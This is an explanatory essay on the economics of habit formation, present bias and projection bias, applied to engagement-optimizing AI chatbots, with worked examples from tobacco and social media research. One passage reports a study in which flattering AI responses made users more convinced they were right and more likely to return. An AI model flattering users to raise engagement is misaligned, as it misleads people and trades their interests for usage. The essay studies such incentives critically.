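# What the economics of habit-forming products predicts about engagement-optimizing AI

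## What is a habit-forming product, and what does it mean to optimize for engagement?

A product is habit-forming if using it today makes a person want more of it later. Tobacco is the standard example. Economists have built models of tobacco, gambling and social media to work out when people use a product more than they would like, and when a seller gains from that. Chatbots and other AI products now raise the same problem. Several companies compete to supply them, and it is not obvious whether competition makes the products more or less compulsive.

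In theory, competition can make online services better or worse for their users. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model free services that earn money from users' attention. In their model, a user with several services to choose from loses little by refusing any one of them, so each service has to be good enough to be worth joining. But each service can also gain by capturing attention that would otherwise go to a rival, and the features that capture attention can make the service worse. Which effect is stronger depends on the market, how sellers charge, and how well users foresee their own behaviour.

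### Habits and self-control

Economists use "addiction" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) divides it into two parts. The first is habit formation, which means that using a product today increases how much a person will want to use it later. Someone who starts drinking coffee at a new job, for example, may soon want it on Sundays too. The second is a self-control problem, a gap between how much a person plans to use a product and how much they use it when the time comes. Someone might plan to spend ten minutes on their phone in bed but spend fifty, and still choose ten when planning for the next night. The extra forty minutes are compulsive use, meaning use beyond what they would have chosen in advance.

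A habit need not hurt anyone. A child who has practised the violin for a year wants to play more than she did at the start, partly because she now plays better. This meets the definition of a habit, since past use has raised present wants, and nobody regrets it. Allcott and colleagues also note that habit formation may reflect learning or investment that benefits the user. So growing use among long-standing customers is poor evidence of harm. A programmer who has learned what an AI coding tool does well will rightly use it more.

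Habit and temptation cause trouble when they combine, because habit carries each lapse into later days. As an invented example, suppose a person plans to spend half an hour a day on an app, temptation adds ten minutes each day, and habit carries half of each day's excess into the next. The excess is ten minutes on the first day, fifteen on the second (ten from temptation and five from habit), and seventeen and a half on the third, and it continues to climb toward twenty. It would stay at ten minutes if there were no habit, and there would be no excess at all without temptation.

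The same distinction applies to product features. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature that is merely engaging makes people want to allow themselves more time in future. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so a company that measures only time spent cannot tell which kind it has built.

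### Some economic terms

Economists call the overall value a person gets from something its utility, and the value of a little more of it, such as one more minute or one more message, its marginal utility. The two can move in opposite directions. A viewer may wish they had never started a mediocre television serial but still find the next episode hard to turn down because every episode ends on a cliffhanger. Ichihashi and Kim define a more addictive service as one that is less worth joining but makes each further minute harder to give up once a person has joined. Their examples include intrusive notifications, infinite scrolling and the "loot boxes" in video games, which give players randomly selected virtual items. The definition doesn't specify what psychological mechanism produces the effect.

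Discounting means giving later outcomes, good or bad, less weight than present ones. A person who values a treat a week away at nine tenths of the same treat today has a weekly discount factor of 0.9. Discounting alone does not create a self-control problem. If she applies the same factor to each week of delay, she will still want next month what she plans for it today. She will want to abandon her plans only if she gives the present extra weight over all later times, which economists call present bias.

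A monopoly is a market with one seller. A user who dislikes the monopolist's product can only go without, so the seller can lower quality until the user is nearly indifferent between the product and nothing. Under competition, the user can also switch to a rival or keep using the rivals she has already joined. Using several competing services at once, such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, is called multi-homing. Using only one is called single-homing.

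Attention revenue is income that rises with the time a user spends or the number of messages they send, and most of it comes from advertising. A flat monthly fee brings in the same amount whether a subscriber sends three messages or three thousand. When services that earn attention revenue share a multi-homing user (one who uses several services) with no free time left, each can gain minutes only by taking them from another. Economists call this business stealing, because the gain comes from rivals and does not increase total use.

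### What counts as engagement

On social media, engagement includes likes, comments, shares and direct messages. A chatbot has fewer of these, but its maker can track how many messages people send, how long a session lasts, how often people return, and whether subscribers renew. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, and more than 700 million used it each week, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarizes an analysis by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Optimizing for engagement means adjusting a product, by testing or by training a model, to raise measures like these.

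A product is useful if people get what they came for, which is different from engagement. A user may send four messages because the first answer opened up an interesting question, or because the first three answers were wrong. Sessions can also get shorter as an assistant improves. OpenAI states in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

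The same statement, though, treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. OpenAI tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they return to what helps them. But smokers also return to cigarettes daily, and there is some evidence that return visits are an unreliable sign of usefulness for chatbots too. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which participants found flattering AI responses more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return to the flattering system with similar questions. They also grew more convinced that they had been in the right. The study measured stated intentions, not actual visits, so it cannot show how large the effect is in ordinary use, but it does show that people can want to return for reasons other than good advice.

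A subscriber's decision to renew may be closer to a considered judgement, because it covers a whole month or year and isn't made in the middle of a conversation. But automatic renewals also include people who forgot to cancel.

The measures also don't always move together. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes a hypothetical app that switches to extremely addictive content. Each session gets longer, but the content repels users, so they start fewer sessions. A company optimizing for session length would keep this content, while one optimizing for return visits might well drop it. Saying that a company optimizes for engagement is therefore incomplete without specifying the measure.

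Anthropic's standard for its assistant, Claude, is closer to the economic one. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the value they get and not from compulsion. Like OpenAI's statement, this describes a company's aims and doesn't show whether its business incentives support them.

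### Assistants, companions and feeds

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write, and carry out tasks across many subjects. Companion chatbots such as Replika are conversational AIs sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. In an AI-driven feed, software predicts which post or video will hold a particular user's attention and shows it next, with no conversation involved.

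Feeds have the closest tie to attention revenue. *A Necessary Evil* (2026) describes how many social media platforms rely on advertising that depends on sustained attention, which they maintain with personalized recommendations, autoplay and notifications that make another item immediately available. Advertising has begun to reach chatbots too. Feeds, and arguably conversations with a companion, also lack the natural stopping point that a request to an assistant usually has, such as when the letter is written or the code runs.

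People may use a product for something other than its intended purpose. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) point out in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* that therapy and companionship have become prominent uses of general-purpose assistants. A lonely person can treat ChatGPT as a companion even if its maker didn't sell it as one, so predictions about companion chatbots may also apply to some users of assistants.

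### Whether to call it addiction

Psychiatrists have not settled whether heavy use of any of these products can be an addiction. The DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, recognizes gambling disorder as the only behavioural addiction, meaning an addiction to an activity rather than a substance. It lists internet gaming disorder among conditions that need further research, and it does not recognize social media use or chatbot use as an addiction.

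The World Health Organization's classification, the ICD-11, also recognizes gaming disorder. According to *Current advances in behavioral addictions*, a 2025 review by Brand, Antons and colleagues, clinicians may diagnose problematic social media use under the ICD-11's residual heading of "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviors". *Social Media Use in Youth* (Velez, Rached and colleagues, 2026), a resource document for the American Psychiatric Association, reports a pooled global estimate of 17% for social media "addiction", but keeps the word in quotation marks and notes that neither manual formally recognizes the condition. Petros Levounis, a former president of the association, told Psychiatric Times (2026) that it may turn out to be a genuine medical disorder, though he thinks it is probably less common than people presume.

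The argument is newer for chatbots, and the evidence is more limited. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, argue that personalized replies, emotional validation and a one-sided social bond could lead users toward behaviour that resembles addiction, such as needing more use for the same satisfaction. Theirs is a viewpoint paper, and they state that by addiction they mean a tendency toward dependence, not a condition that meets diagnostic criteria. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) treats chatbot addiction as a new behavioural addiction, with separate types for escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". It draws on accounts from online forums, which are useful for finding varied cases but are poor evidence of how common they are. The paper describes cases as relatively rare.

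In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) reject the label "ChatGPT addiction". They count at least four scales for measuring it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Those criteria fit chatbots poorly. Steadily rising use is a warning sign with heroin, but with a work tool it may only reflect a heavier workload. Before calling a behaviour addictive, Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues want convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and they find that research on chatbots has not provided it. The Psychiatric Times commentary *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025) compares AI companies to drug cartels and warns of harmful compulsive use, especially among the young, but it also argues that it is far too early to add chatbot diagnoses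 to the diagnostic manuals.

"Problematic use" is the more careful term for now. Suh and colleagues define problematic AI use as use that a person has trouble controlling and that interferes with the rest of their life. This definition doesn't assume a cause, and it focuses on harm rather than hours of use. A child who plays games for two or three hours a night may be no cause for concern if they have good grades, play sports and see friends, according to the American Psychiatric Association's public guide *Technology Addictions*. Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 adults a year after asking why they used AI, and only seven scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale. Scores correlated with frequency of use (0.44), but more strongly with using AI to manage feelings and difficulties (0.69). The survey measured all three at the same time, so it cannot show which came first.

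The term "problematic use" can have a looser meaning, however. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in a trial over harm to young users that he and his colleagues use it for someone who spends more time on the app than they feel good about (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram chief grilled over his previous use of 'addiction' to describe smartphones*). This definition does not require that the use disrupt a person's life. Mosseri also denied that people can be clinically addicted to social media, and his company, as a defendant, had an obvious interest in the milder term. A jury later found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google negligent in the design of their platforms, but the verdict did not settle whether clinical addiction to social media exists. Still, Mosseri's definition is very close to what economists mean by a self-control problem.

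Economists can measure that problem without a psychiatric definition because their own definition refers only to choices. To detect a habit, a researcher can pay people to use an app less for a few weeks, then see whether their use stays lower after the payments stop. To detect a self-control problem, the researcher can offer people a commitment device, which is a limit they set now to bind their later behaviour, and see whether they accept it and will pay to keep it. People without a self-control problem have little reason to want such a limit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran both tests on social media use in a field experiment with about 2,000 American adults.

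A scale for problematic use does not serve the same purpose. Suh and colleagues, for instance, left out the question closest to the economic idea, which asks about failed attempts to cut back, because it overlapped with another scale in their survey.

The economic test can also miss problems, because it compares people's behaviour with their own plans. Someone who plans to spend every evening with a companion chatbot, and does, shows no self-control problem, though a clinician might worry about the friends she no longer sees. The test is also difficult to apply to adolescents. Allcott and colleagues caution that they may not yet have well-formed long-run preferences about how much use is good for them, in which case researchers would have no settled plan to compare with their behaviour.

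## What happens if people foresee their own addiction?

In the simplest case, a person knows that a product is habit-forming and takes this into account before using it. Becker and Murphy (1988) worked out how such a person would behave in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They call people "rational" if they follow a consistent plan to get the most satisfaction over time, by their own standards, even if the plan gives the distant future very little weight. Becker and Murphy argued that even strong addictions usually fit this description. If they are right, people who use a product heavily have judged that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the risk of getting hooked.

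### The model

A person divides their money between a habit-forming product and everything else. Their satisfaction at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is use of the product, y is spending on other things, and S is the consumption stock, the accumulated effect of past use. The stock grows with use and fades at a rate δ:

change in S = c − δS

The stock changes how well off the person is. A smoker with a large stock has worse health and gets less from each cigarette, while a violinist with a large stock plays better. With any habit, a larger stock also makes the person want the next unit more.

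A person who looks ahead compares the pleasure of a little more use with what Becker and Murphy call its full price, which is the market price plus the value of any future harm, minus the value of any future benefit. Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs $8 and a smoker puts the future harm from smoking it at $5. The full price is $13, so she buys the pack only if smoking it is worth at least $13 to her. Music lessons have a full price below their market price because they bring future benefits.

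Now suppose she smokes more this month. Her stock will be larger next month, so she will want cigarettes more. But the full price may also be higher, because further damage may be worse for someone whose lungs are already damaged. She will smoke more next month only if the craving grows by more than the full price does. When satisfaction has a simple (quadratic) form, this happens if

(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

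Here α_cS is the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the marginal utility of use, or roughly the strength of the craving, and −α_SS is how quickly the harm from extra stock worsens as the stock grows. Both include effects on earnings, so they depend on the person as well as the product. For example, drinking on the job lowers an airline pilot's earnings more than a janitor's. The person discounts the future at rate σ, and the stock fades at rate δ. A higher σ makes the condition easier to meet because the person cares less about future harm, and a higher δ does so because the harm passes sooner.

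Economists call this condition adjacent complementarity. When it holds, Becker and Murphy call the person potentially addicted to the product. Craving is necessary for the condition, but it is sufficient only for someone who ignores the future altogether. The condition depends on whether extra stock becomes more harmful or less beneficial as the stock builds up, not on whether the stock is good or bad overall, so people can be addicted to jogging or religion in this sense.

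### Tipping points

A numerical example shows how a strong habit differs from a weak one. Suppose a person's best plan is to use c = a + bS each month, where S is the stock of past use and b measures how strongly that stock drives present use. If half the stock fades every month (δ = 0.5), next month's stock is 0.5S + c.

With a weak habit, where a = 1 and b = 0.3, the stock settles at 5. At that level 2.5 units fade each month, and use of 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 replaces them. Use gradually falls for someone who starts above 5 and rises for someone who starts below it.

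Now let a = −1 and b = 0.6. The stock can stay constant at 10, where 5 units fade and the person uses 5. But someone who starts at 11 uses 5.6 units and loses only 5.5, so the stock rises to 11.1 and keeps climbing. Someone who starts at 9 uses 4.4 and loses 4.5, so the stock falls to 8.9 and keeps falling. After twenty-three months, the person who started at 9 has quit and the one who started at 11 uses more than 10 units a month. A stock of 10 is a tipping point because b is larger than δ, which means each extra unit of stock increases use by more than the amount of that unit that fades.

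Use can't rise forever. Becker and Murphy assume that the effect of past use on present use weakens as the stock gets large, which creates a stable level of heavy use above the tipping point. In the example, a ceiling of 10 units a month would have the same effect, and the stock would settle at 20. People then end up at either zero or heavy use, with few in between. Becker and Murphy point to cigarettes and cocaine, which most people use either a lot or hardly at all. Drinking is spread more evenly, presumably because alcohol isn't addictive for many drinkers.

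Small changes can have large effects near a tipping point. If a price cut raises a from −1 to −0.8, the tipping point falls from 10 to 8, and the person who started at 9 escalates instead of quitting. A temporary shock can also cause lasting escalation. Suppose a divorce raises a to −0.5 for three months. The same person's stock climbs from 9 to 9.4, then 9.84, then 10.32. When the stress ends and a returns to −1, her stock is above the tipping point of 10, so her use keeps growing. Becker and Murphy use this mechanism to explain why some soldiers who took drugs in Vietnam remained addicted at home, although most did not.

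The escalation in the example requires some impatience. The gap between the stock and the tipping point grows by 10% each month. In Becker and Murphy's equations, the gap can grow at no more than half the rate at which the person discounts the future, so the person in the example must discount it by at least roughly 20% a month. Someone more patient would foresee the escalation and consume less to avoid it.

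### Quitting and bingeing

In the example, the person who quits does so gradually. Becker and Murphy show that with a still stronger addiction, the gradual path disappears and use jumps at a critical level of the stock. Just above that level, the person expects to smoke heavily in future, which makes heavy smoking worthwhile now. Just below it, she expects to have quit soon, which makes smoking now less worthwhile. A smoker whose stock slips below the critical level therefore stops at once. By quitting "cold turkey," she accepts a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain.

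Failed attempts to quit also fit the model, at least in part. A smoker may not know which method will work for her, so she tries a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argue that people in both groups will make the change once they find a way to do it whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

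The model needs a second stock to explain binges, because a single stock can't produce cycles. In Becker and Murphy's example, overeating, one stock is a taste for eating, which builds and fades quickly. The other is body weight, which changes slowly and makes a person want to eat less as it rises. Eating strengthens the taste for eating, so the person eats more and more until they have gained enough weight to curb their appetite. The taste then fades, and they keep eating little until their weight is low enough for the cycle to start again.

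A common objection is that the model implies addicts are happy, while real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, for example after a bereavement or the loss of a job. In their model, addicts may be miserable, but they would be more miserable without the drug. This answers the objection, but it doesn't explain why an addict would regret having started.

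### Tests with cigarette prices

The model's most distinctive prediction is that people respond to expected price changes before they happen. A smoker who knows that cigarettes will cost more next year expects to smoke less then, so building up her habit is less worthwhile and she cuts down now. A myopic smoker, who ignores the future, also has habits, but she responds only to past and present prices.

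In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990) looked for this response in annual cigarette sales across American states from 1955 to 1985. They estimated that a permanent 10% price rise cuts smoking by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run, as the effects of past smoking fade. A one-year rise cuts smoking by 3% that year, 1.5% the year after, and about 0.7% the year before. In a later version of the paper, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) again found a long-run response almost twice the short-run one.

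The drop in smoking in the year before a price rise is the evidence of foresight. Myopic smokers with habits would also take time to adjust, so the difference between the short-run and long-run responses isn't evidence of it. One result fitted the theory badly. The 1990 estimates imply that smokers value next year at only 31% to 64% as much as this year, which Becker and colleagues considered implausibly low. They suggested that smokers can't predict prices well, which would make the measured response to future prices too small.

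The difficulty of predicting prices is also a reason to doubt the test. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2000), Gruber and Köszegi found that of 160 state cigarette tax changes between 1973 and 1996, only 8 were enacted at least a year before they took effect, so smokers would have had to guess the rest. Gruber and Köszegi repeated the analysis with data up to 1997 and at first got similar results. But if smoking in a state is falling for other reasons while prices rise, higher future prices will go with lower present smoking even if nobody looks ahead. When they allowed each state its own trend in smoking, the effect of future prices became too small to distinguish from zero, and higher future taxes appeared to *increase* present smoking.

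Gruber and Köszegi then devised a better test, using the gap, often weeks or months, between when a state passes a tax rise and when it takes effect. During that gap, smokers can know about the rise without yet paying it. The 2001 version of *Is Addiction "Rational"?* compares smoking before and during these gaps, accounting for differences between states and between months.

Cigarette sales were a misleading measure of smoking because people stocked up before the tax rose. California announced in November 1988 that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales rose from 6.7 packs a head in November to 8.7 in December, then fell to about 6. To measure smoking, Gruber and Köszegi used birth records from 1989 to 1996, which cover about 4 million births a year and include how much each mother smoked. Mothers smoked less once a tax rise had been enacted, even before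 it took effect. An announced increase worth 10% of the price cut their smoking by about 1.8%, and the result remained when Gruber and Köszegi allowed for separate state trends.

This is good evidence that some smokers look ahead, though pregnant women and new mothers have unusual reasons to think about the future. Other smokers may look ahead less. Chaloupka's *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, which used a survey of individuals, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than older and more educated ones.

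The test also doesn't show whether people stick to their plans. Gruber and Köszegi built a second model in which smokers look ahead but have present bias, and these smokers also cut down when they expect a price rise. Gruber and Köszegi's data could not distinguish between the two models.

### Is milk addictive?

The original test for rational addiction should find none in ordinary groceries. *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied it to national consumption figures, and milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive. In the Canadian data, milk even looked more addictive than cigarettes.

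The test can mislead because it uses next year's consumption to explain this year's. Consumption of most goods changes slowly, so the two figures are similar whether or not people plan ahead. Auld and Grootendorst simulated goods that weren't addictive and confirmed that the test often produces false positives when consumption is persistent from year to year. A positive result is therefore weak evidence of addiction unless the same method gives a negative result for goods like milk.

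Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, proposed a different equation that leaves out next year's consumption. They used it to test whether next year's price helps explain this year's use, given last year's use and recent prices. In the same Canadian data, cigarette use fell when next year's price was going to be higher, but the estimates for the other three goods were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

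This answers the charge that the theory can't be tested, but the new test is not very strict. Dragone and Raggi count a response in either direction as evidence of foresight, because people may stock up before a price rise. Their estimate for milk was positive and fairly large, and might have passed with more data. As with the announced-tax test, passing would not rule out self-control problems.

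### Learning too late

In Becker and Murphy's model, people know from the start how a product will affect them. *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1995) drops this assumption. In its model, an addictive product harms some people more than others, and nobody knows for certain how much it will harm them until they use it. People revise their beliefs sensibly as they use it, but some still become addicted, and they regret both their past use and their first guess about the danger.

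Suppose a drug gives 95% of people enjoyment worth $10 but costs the other 5%, who are prone to addiction, $100. Someone who knows these odds but not her own type expects to gain 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $100 = $4.50, so she tries it. If she turns out to be prone, she'll regret it, although the choice was reasonable at the time. Tipping points make this worse, because she can learn her type only by using the drug, and by then her stock of past use may be so high that she wouldn't choose to quit.

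Regret is a poor test of whether people choose rationally, because some users will regret any gamble of this kind. It is more useful to ask whether people know the odds. If the true risk were 20%, the same gamble would lose $12 on average, and a person who still believed it was 5% would take it by mistake. She would need better information, but her mistake would not show that she lacked self-control.

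A survey that finds addicts to be impatient also can't show that impatience made them addicts. *Myopia and Addictive Behaviour* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1998) presents a later model, which assumes that past use itself makes people discount the future more. If so, short-sighted addicts and far-sighted abstainers may have started out the same.

### What the model implies for sellers and for policy

Becker and Murphy's paper doesn't include sellers, but the full price suggests how foresight would limit them. Suppose an app maker adds a feature that strengthens the habit and causes future harm, which a user values at $3 a month. A user who foresees this will pay $3 a month less for the app, or will want improvements worth that much before she joins. The maker gains only if the feature brings in more than $3 a month, for instance from advertising. Sellers may still want to create habits, and may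 price their products accordingly, but they have to compensate new customers who foresee the harm. This protection is weaker for people who already have a large stock, since they depend more on the product.

The main policy implication is that heavy use is not in itself evidence of a mistake. In the tipping-point example, the heavy user and the person who quit were both following their best plans. Gruber and Köszegi explain that, under the rational addiction model, a government therefore has reason to tax or restrict a product only for the costs that users impose on others, such as the harm to a child from smoking during pregnancy. The government may also have a case for informing people, especially if they are likely to misjudge the risk, but it has no reason to protect well-informed adults from themselves. This conclusion no longer holds if people fail to follow their own plans, and a tax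 might then also help the smokers who pay it.

The strongest evidence against the model would be people paying for commitment devices. A rational addict might well buy nicotine gum, which makes quitting less unpleasant, but would not pay for a penalty that makes smoking more unpleasant. Yet Gruber and Köszegi cite studies in which smokers bet with friends that they would quit, and one in which subjects tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette over their daily limit. These studies show that some smokers accept such penalties, but not how many do, and the subjects who tore up dollar bills did so as part of an experimental treatment.

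Systematic errors in people's forecasts would also be evidence against it. In American data that Gruber and Köszegi cite, 56% of high-school seniors who smoked said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31% of them had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. The learning that Orphanides and Zervos describe could explain part of this, since teenagers have had little time to find out how hard quitting is.

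Adult smokers are harder to explain this way. Gruber and Köszegi report that the average American smoker in the early 1990s tried to quit about every eight and a half months, and that 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. A smoker searching for the right method might fail several times, as Becker and Murphy suggest. But after years of trying she should have a fair idea of her chances, and if she still expects each attempt to succeed, she is not foreseeing her own addiction.

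## What changes when people misjudge or cannot control their future use?

A person who keeps failing to quit may be changing her mind when it is time to stop. She may also have misjudged beforehand what that moment would be like. Economists model these problems separately because they have different remedies and a product's designer can use them in different ways.

### Present bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, use a formula that has become standard. A person values present and future satisfaction as

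u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + …

where u₀ is today's satisfaction, u₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. Today has a weight of 1, tomorrow βδ, and the day after βδ². Here δ is the ordinary discount factor (Becker and Murphy used the same letter for the rate at which the stock fades), and β, which is below 1, is the present bias. When a person compares tomorrow with the day after, β cancels out and only δ matters. When she compares today with tomorrow, both matter.

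Suppose a session on an app gives someone 10 units of enjoyment right away and 12 units of harm later, say from lost sleep. Let β = 0.7 and δ = 1. The day before, the enjoyment and the harm are both in the future, so β shrinks them equally. Since 10 − 12 is negative, she plans to skip the session. In the moment, the enjoyment counts in full but the harm counts as only 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. The session now seems worth 10 − 8.4 = 1.6, so she opens the app, even though she has learned nothing new and the app is the same.

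Economists call the part of the cost that she ignores an internality, because it falls on her own later self. Here it is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. If she had to pay 3.6 immediately to open the app, the session would be worth 10 − 8.4 − 3.6 = −2, and she would skip it as planned. She would still open the app for a session worth 13, which she would also have chosen in advance. If the charge came later, it would have to be about 5.1 to have the same effect, because she would discount it too.

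A β of 0.7 is a fairly strong bias. Psychological studies of small rewards suggest that people discount by 10% to 30% a week, which Gruber and Köszegi take to imply a β of at least 0.7.

### A tax for the smoker's own sake

Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model. This barely changed the predicted response to prices, but it meant that a tax should cover some of the harm smokers do to themselves as well as the harm they do to others. Gruber and Köszegi estimated the harm to smokers from early death alone. They valued a worker's life at $6.4 million, which made an extra year at the end of a smoker's life worth $99,110. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, so the estimate comes to about $30.45 per pack.

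They then assumed a mild monthly bias, with β = 0.9 and δ = 1. By the reasoning of the app example, the tax should be a tenth of $30.45, or about $3.05. But their smokers know about their own bias, and already hold back a little now in order to smoke less later. The best tax is therefore lower:

tax = (1 − β) × H × [1 − (1 − f)(1 + λ)] / [1 − (1 − f)(1 + (1 − β)λ)]

Here H is the harm per pack, f is the share of the stock that fades each month, and λ is how much an extra unit of stock raises smoking. If f = 0.6 and λ = 0.7, the fraction is 0.32 / 0.572, or about 0.56, and the tax is $1.70 a pack.

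Other plausible values gave taxes from $0.33 to $2.89 a pack. The lowest figure assumes a strong habit that fades slowly, so smoking would keep falling long after a tax rise. In Gruber and Köszegi's data, smoking settled much faster, so they concluded that the tax should be at least about a dollar a pack higher than the rational addiction model implies. The average American cigarette tax at the time was 65 cents.

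The dollar figure illustrates what a modest bias would justify. Gruber and Köszegi assumed that bias, and their data were too imprecise to measure it. Their estimate of harm leaves out illness before death, which makes it too low, but it also attributes the whole difference in lifespan between smokers and non-smokers to smoking, which may make it too high.

### Naivety about self-control

O'Donoghue and Rabin call people with present bias sophisticated if they know they have it, and naive if they expect to have no self-control problem from tomorrow onward.

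The difference matters most for quitting. As an invented example, suppose a habit leaves someone 2 units worse off each day than she would be without it, and quitting takes one miserable day that leaves her 10 units worse off. Again let β = 0.7 and δ = 1. If she quits today, she loses 10. If she plans to quit tomorrow, she loses 2 today and discounts tomorrow's loss to 0.7 × 10 = 7, for a total of 9, so she would rather wait. If she is naive, she believes she will quit tomorrow, but she faces the same choice the next day and puts it off again. After thirty days she has lost 60 by putting off a loss of 10.

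A sophisticated person also prefers to quit tomorrow, but she knows she will be tempted to delay again. A two-day delay would total 2 + 0.7 × (2 + 10) = 10.4, which is worse than quitting today, so she will delay by at most one day.

Foresight doesn't always help people avoid addiction. Someone who expects to get hooked whatever she does today has less reason to abstain, because abstaining only postpones the habit. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the pessimism effect. It works against an incentive effect, in which a person abstains now to make abstaining later easier. In a model where temptation stays the same throughout life, the pessimism effect can lead sophisticated people into addictions that naive people would avoid.

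O'Donoghue and Rabin think this is unrealistic because drugs are usually more tempting in youth. A sophisticated person who expects to outgrow the temptation has a reason to resist it. A naive person may start while the temptation is strong, intending to stop, and then put off quitting indefinitely. They conclude that self-control problems are a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only when people are at least partly unaware of them. This theoretical result comes from a simple model in which people either use a product or don't, but it suggests that misjudging future use does more harm than weak self-control alone.

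Naivety may also explain an odd result from the cigarette studies, where Becker, Grossman and Murphy's estimates implied that smokers hardly cared about the following year. Naive smokers would give the same impression even if they cared a good deal, because they expect to smoke little next year and so think next year's price matters little to them.

### Projection bias and inattention

People can also misjudge how much they will want something. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. In their model,

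predicted utility = (1 − α) × true future utility + α × utility with today's tastes

where α is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. Suppose an evening on an app is worth 2 to a new user and will be worth 10 once she has the habit. If α = 0.5, she predicts 6. She expects the app to grow on her, but only half as much as it will. She may sign up for a few weeks and sincerely plan to leave, even if she has no present bias at all.

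In one experiment, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, at a time when they would be full. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 42% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who were full. In another experiment, heroin addicts at a clinic chose between money and an extra dose of a substitute drug five days later. Those who chose just before that day's dose valued the extra dose almost twice as much as those who chose just after it.

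Young smokers also underestimate how likely they are to keep smoking. Among high-school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, only 15% thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that some of this error could come from overconfidence about self-control. The snack and heroin studies are better evidence of projection bias, because they compare people who differed mainly in how they felt when they chose.

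Inattention to habit is a simpler mistake than projection bias, in which a person thinks about her future wants but gets them wrong. An inattentive person doesn't consider that using the product today will affect what she wants later, so she leaves the habit out of what Becker and Murphy call the full price. Allcott and colleagues found evidence of such inattention among social media users, who were also partly unaware of their self-control problems.

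Inattention probably varies between products. At least some of the mothers who smoked less before a tax rise took effect must have been paying attention to their habit. But smokers have heard for decades that cigarettes are addictive, while someone who opens a new app may never have considered whether it is habit-forming.

### Cue-triggered use

In all the cases so far, people do what seems best to them at the time. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person is sometimes in a "cold" mode, in which she considers all her options and their consequences, and sometimes in a "hot" mode, in which she uses the drug whatever she prefers. Each period works as follows:

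1. In the cold mode, she chooses how to spend the period. She can go where the drug is around (a party), avoid it (an evening at home), or enter a clinic where she can't get it.
2. She then meets cues by chance, such as a smell or a television commercial. A cue may put her into the hot mode. This is likelier at the party than at home, and likelier the more she has used the drug before.
3. In the hot mode she always uses the drug if she can get it. In the cold mode she decides by weighing the consequences, including the risk of more hot modes in future.
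4. Using the drug moves her one step up a scale of addiction, and abstaining moves her one step down. She can never return to the bottom step, where people have not tried the drug and cues have no effect.

Her preferences are the same in both modes, so using the app in the hot mode is a mistake by her own standards, even at that moment. With present bias, the charge of 3.6 stopped the unwanted session because the user compared it with her enjoyment. In the hot mode she does not compare the two, so she pays the charge and uses the app anyway. A price can still influence what she does in the cold mode, such as whether she goes to the party.

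Bernheim and Rangel base the hot mode on research suggesting that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting a drug and for liking it. Long-term addicts often keep taking a drug after most of the pleasure has gone. They relapse more in places where they used it before. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that most of the soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam quit after returning home because they encountered fewer drug cues there.

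The model also explains why people enter clinics that lock the drug away. If addicts went only to reduce their cravings, they would prefer a clinic that kept the drug available on request. In the published version of *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that addicts understand their susceptibility and manage it.

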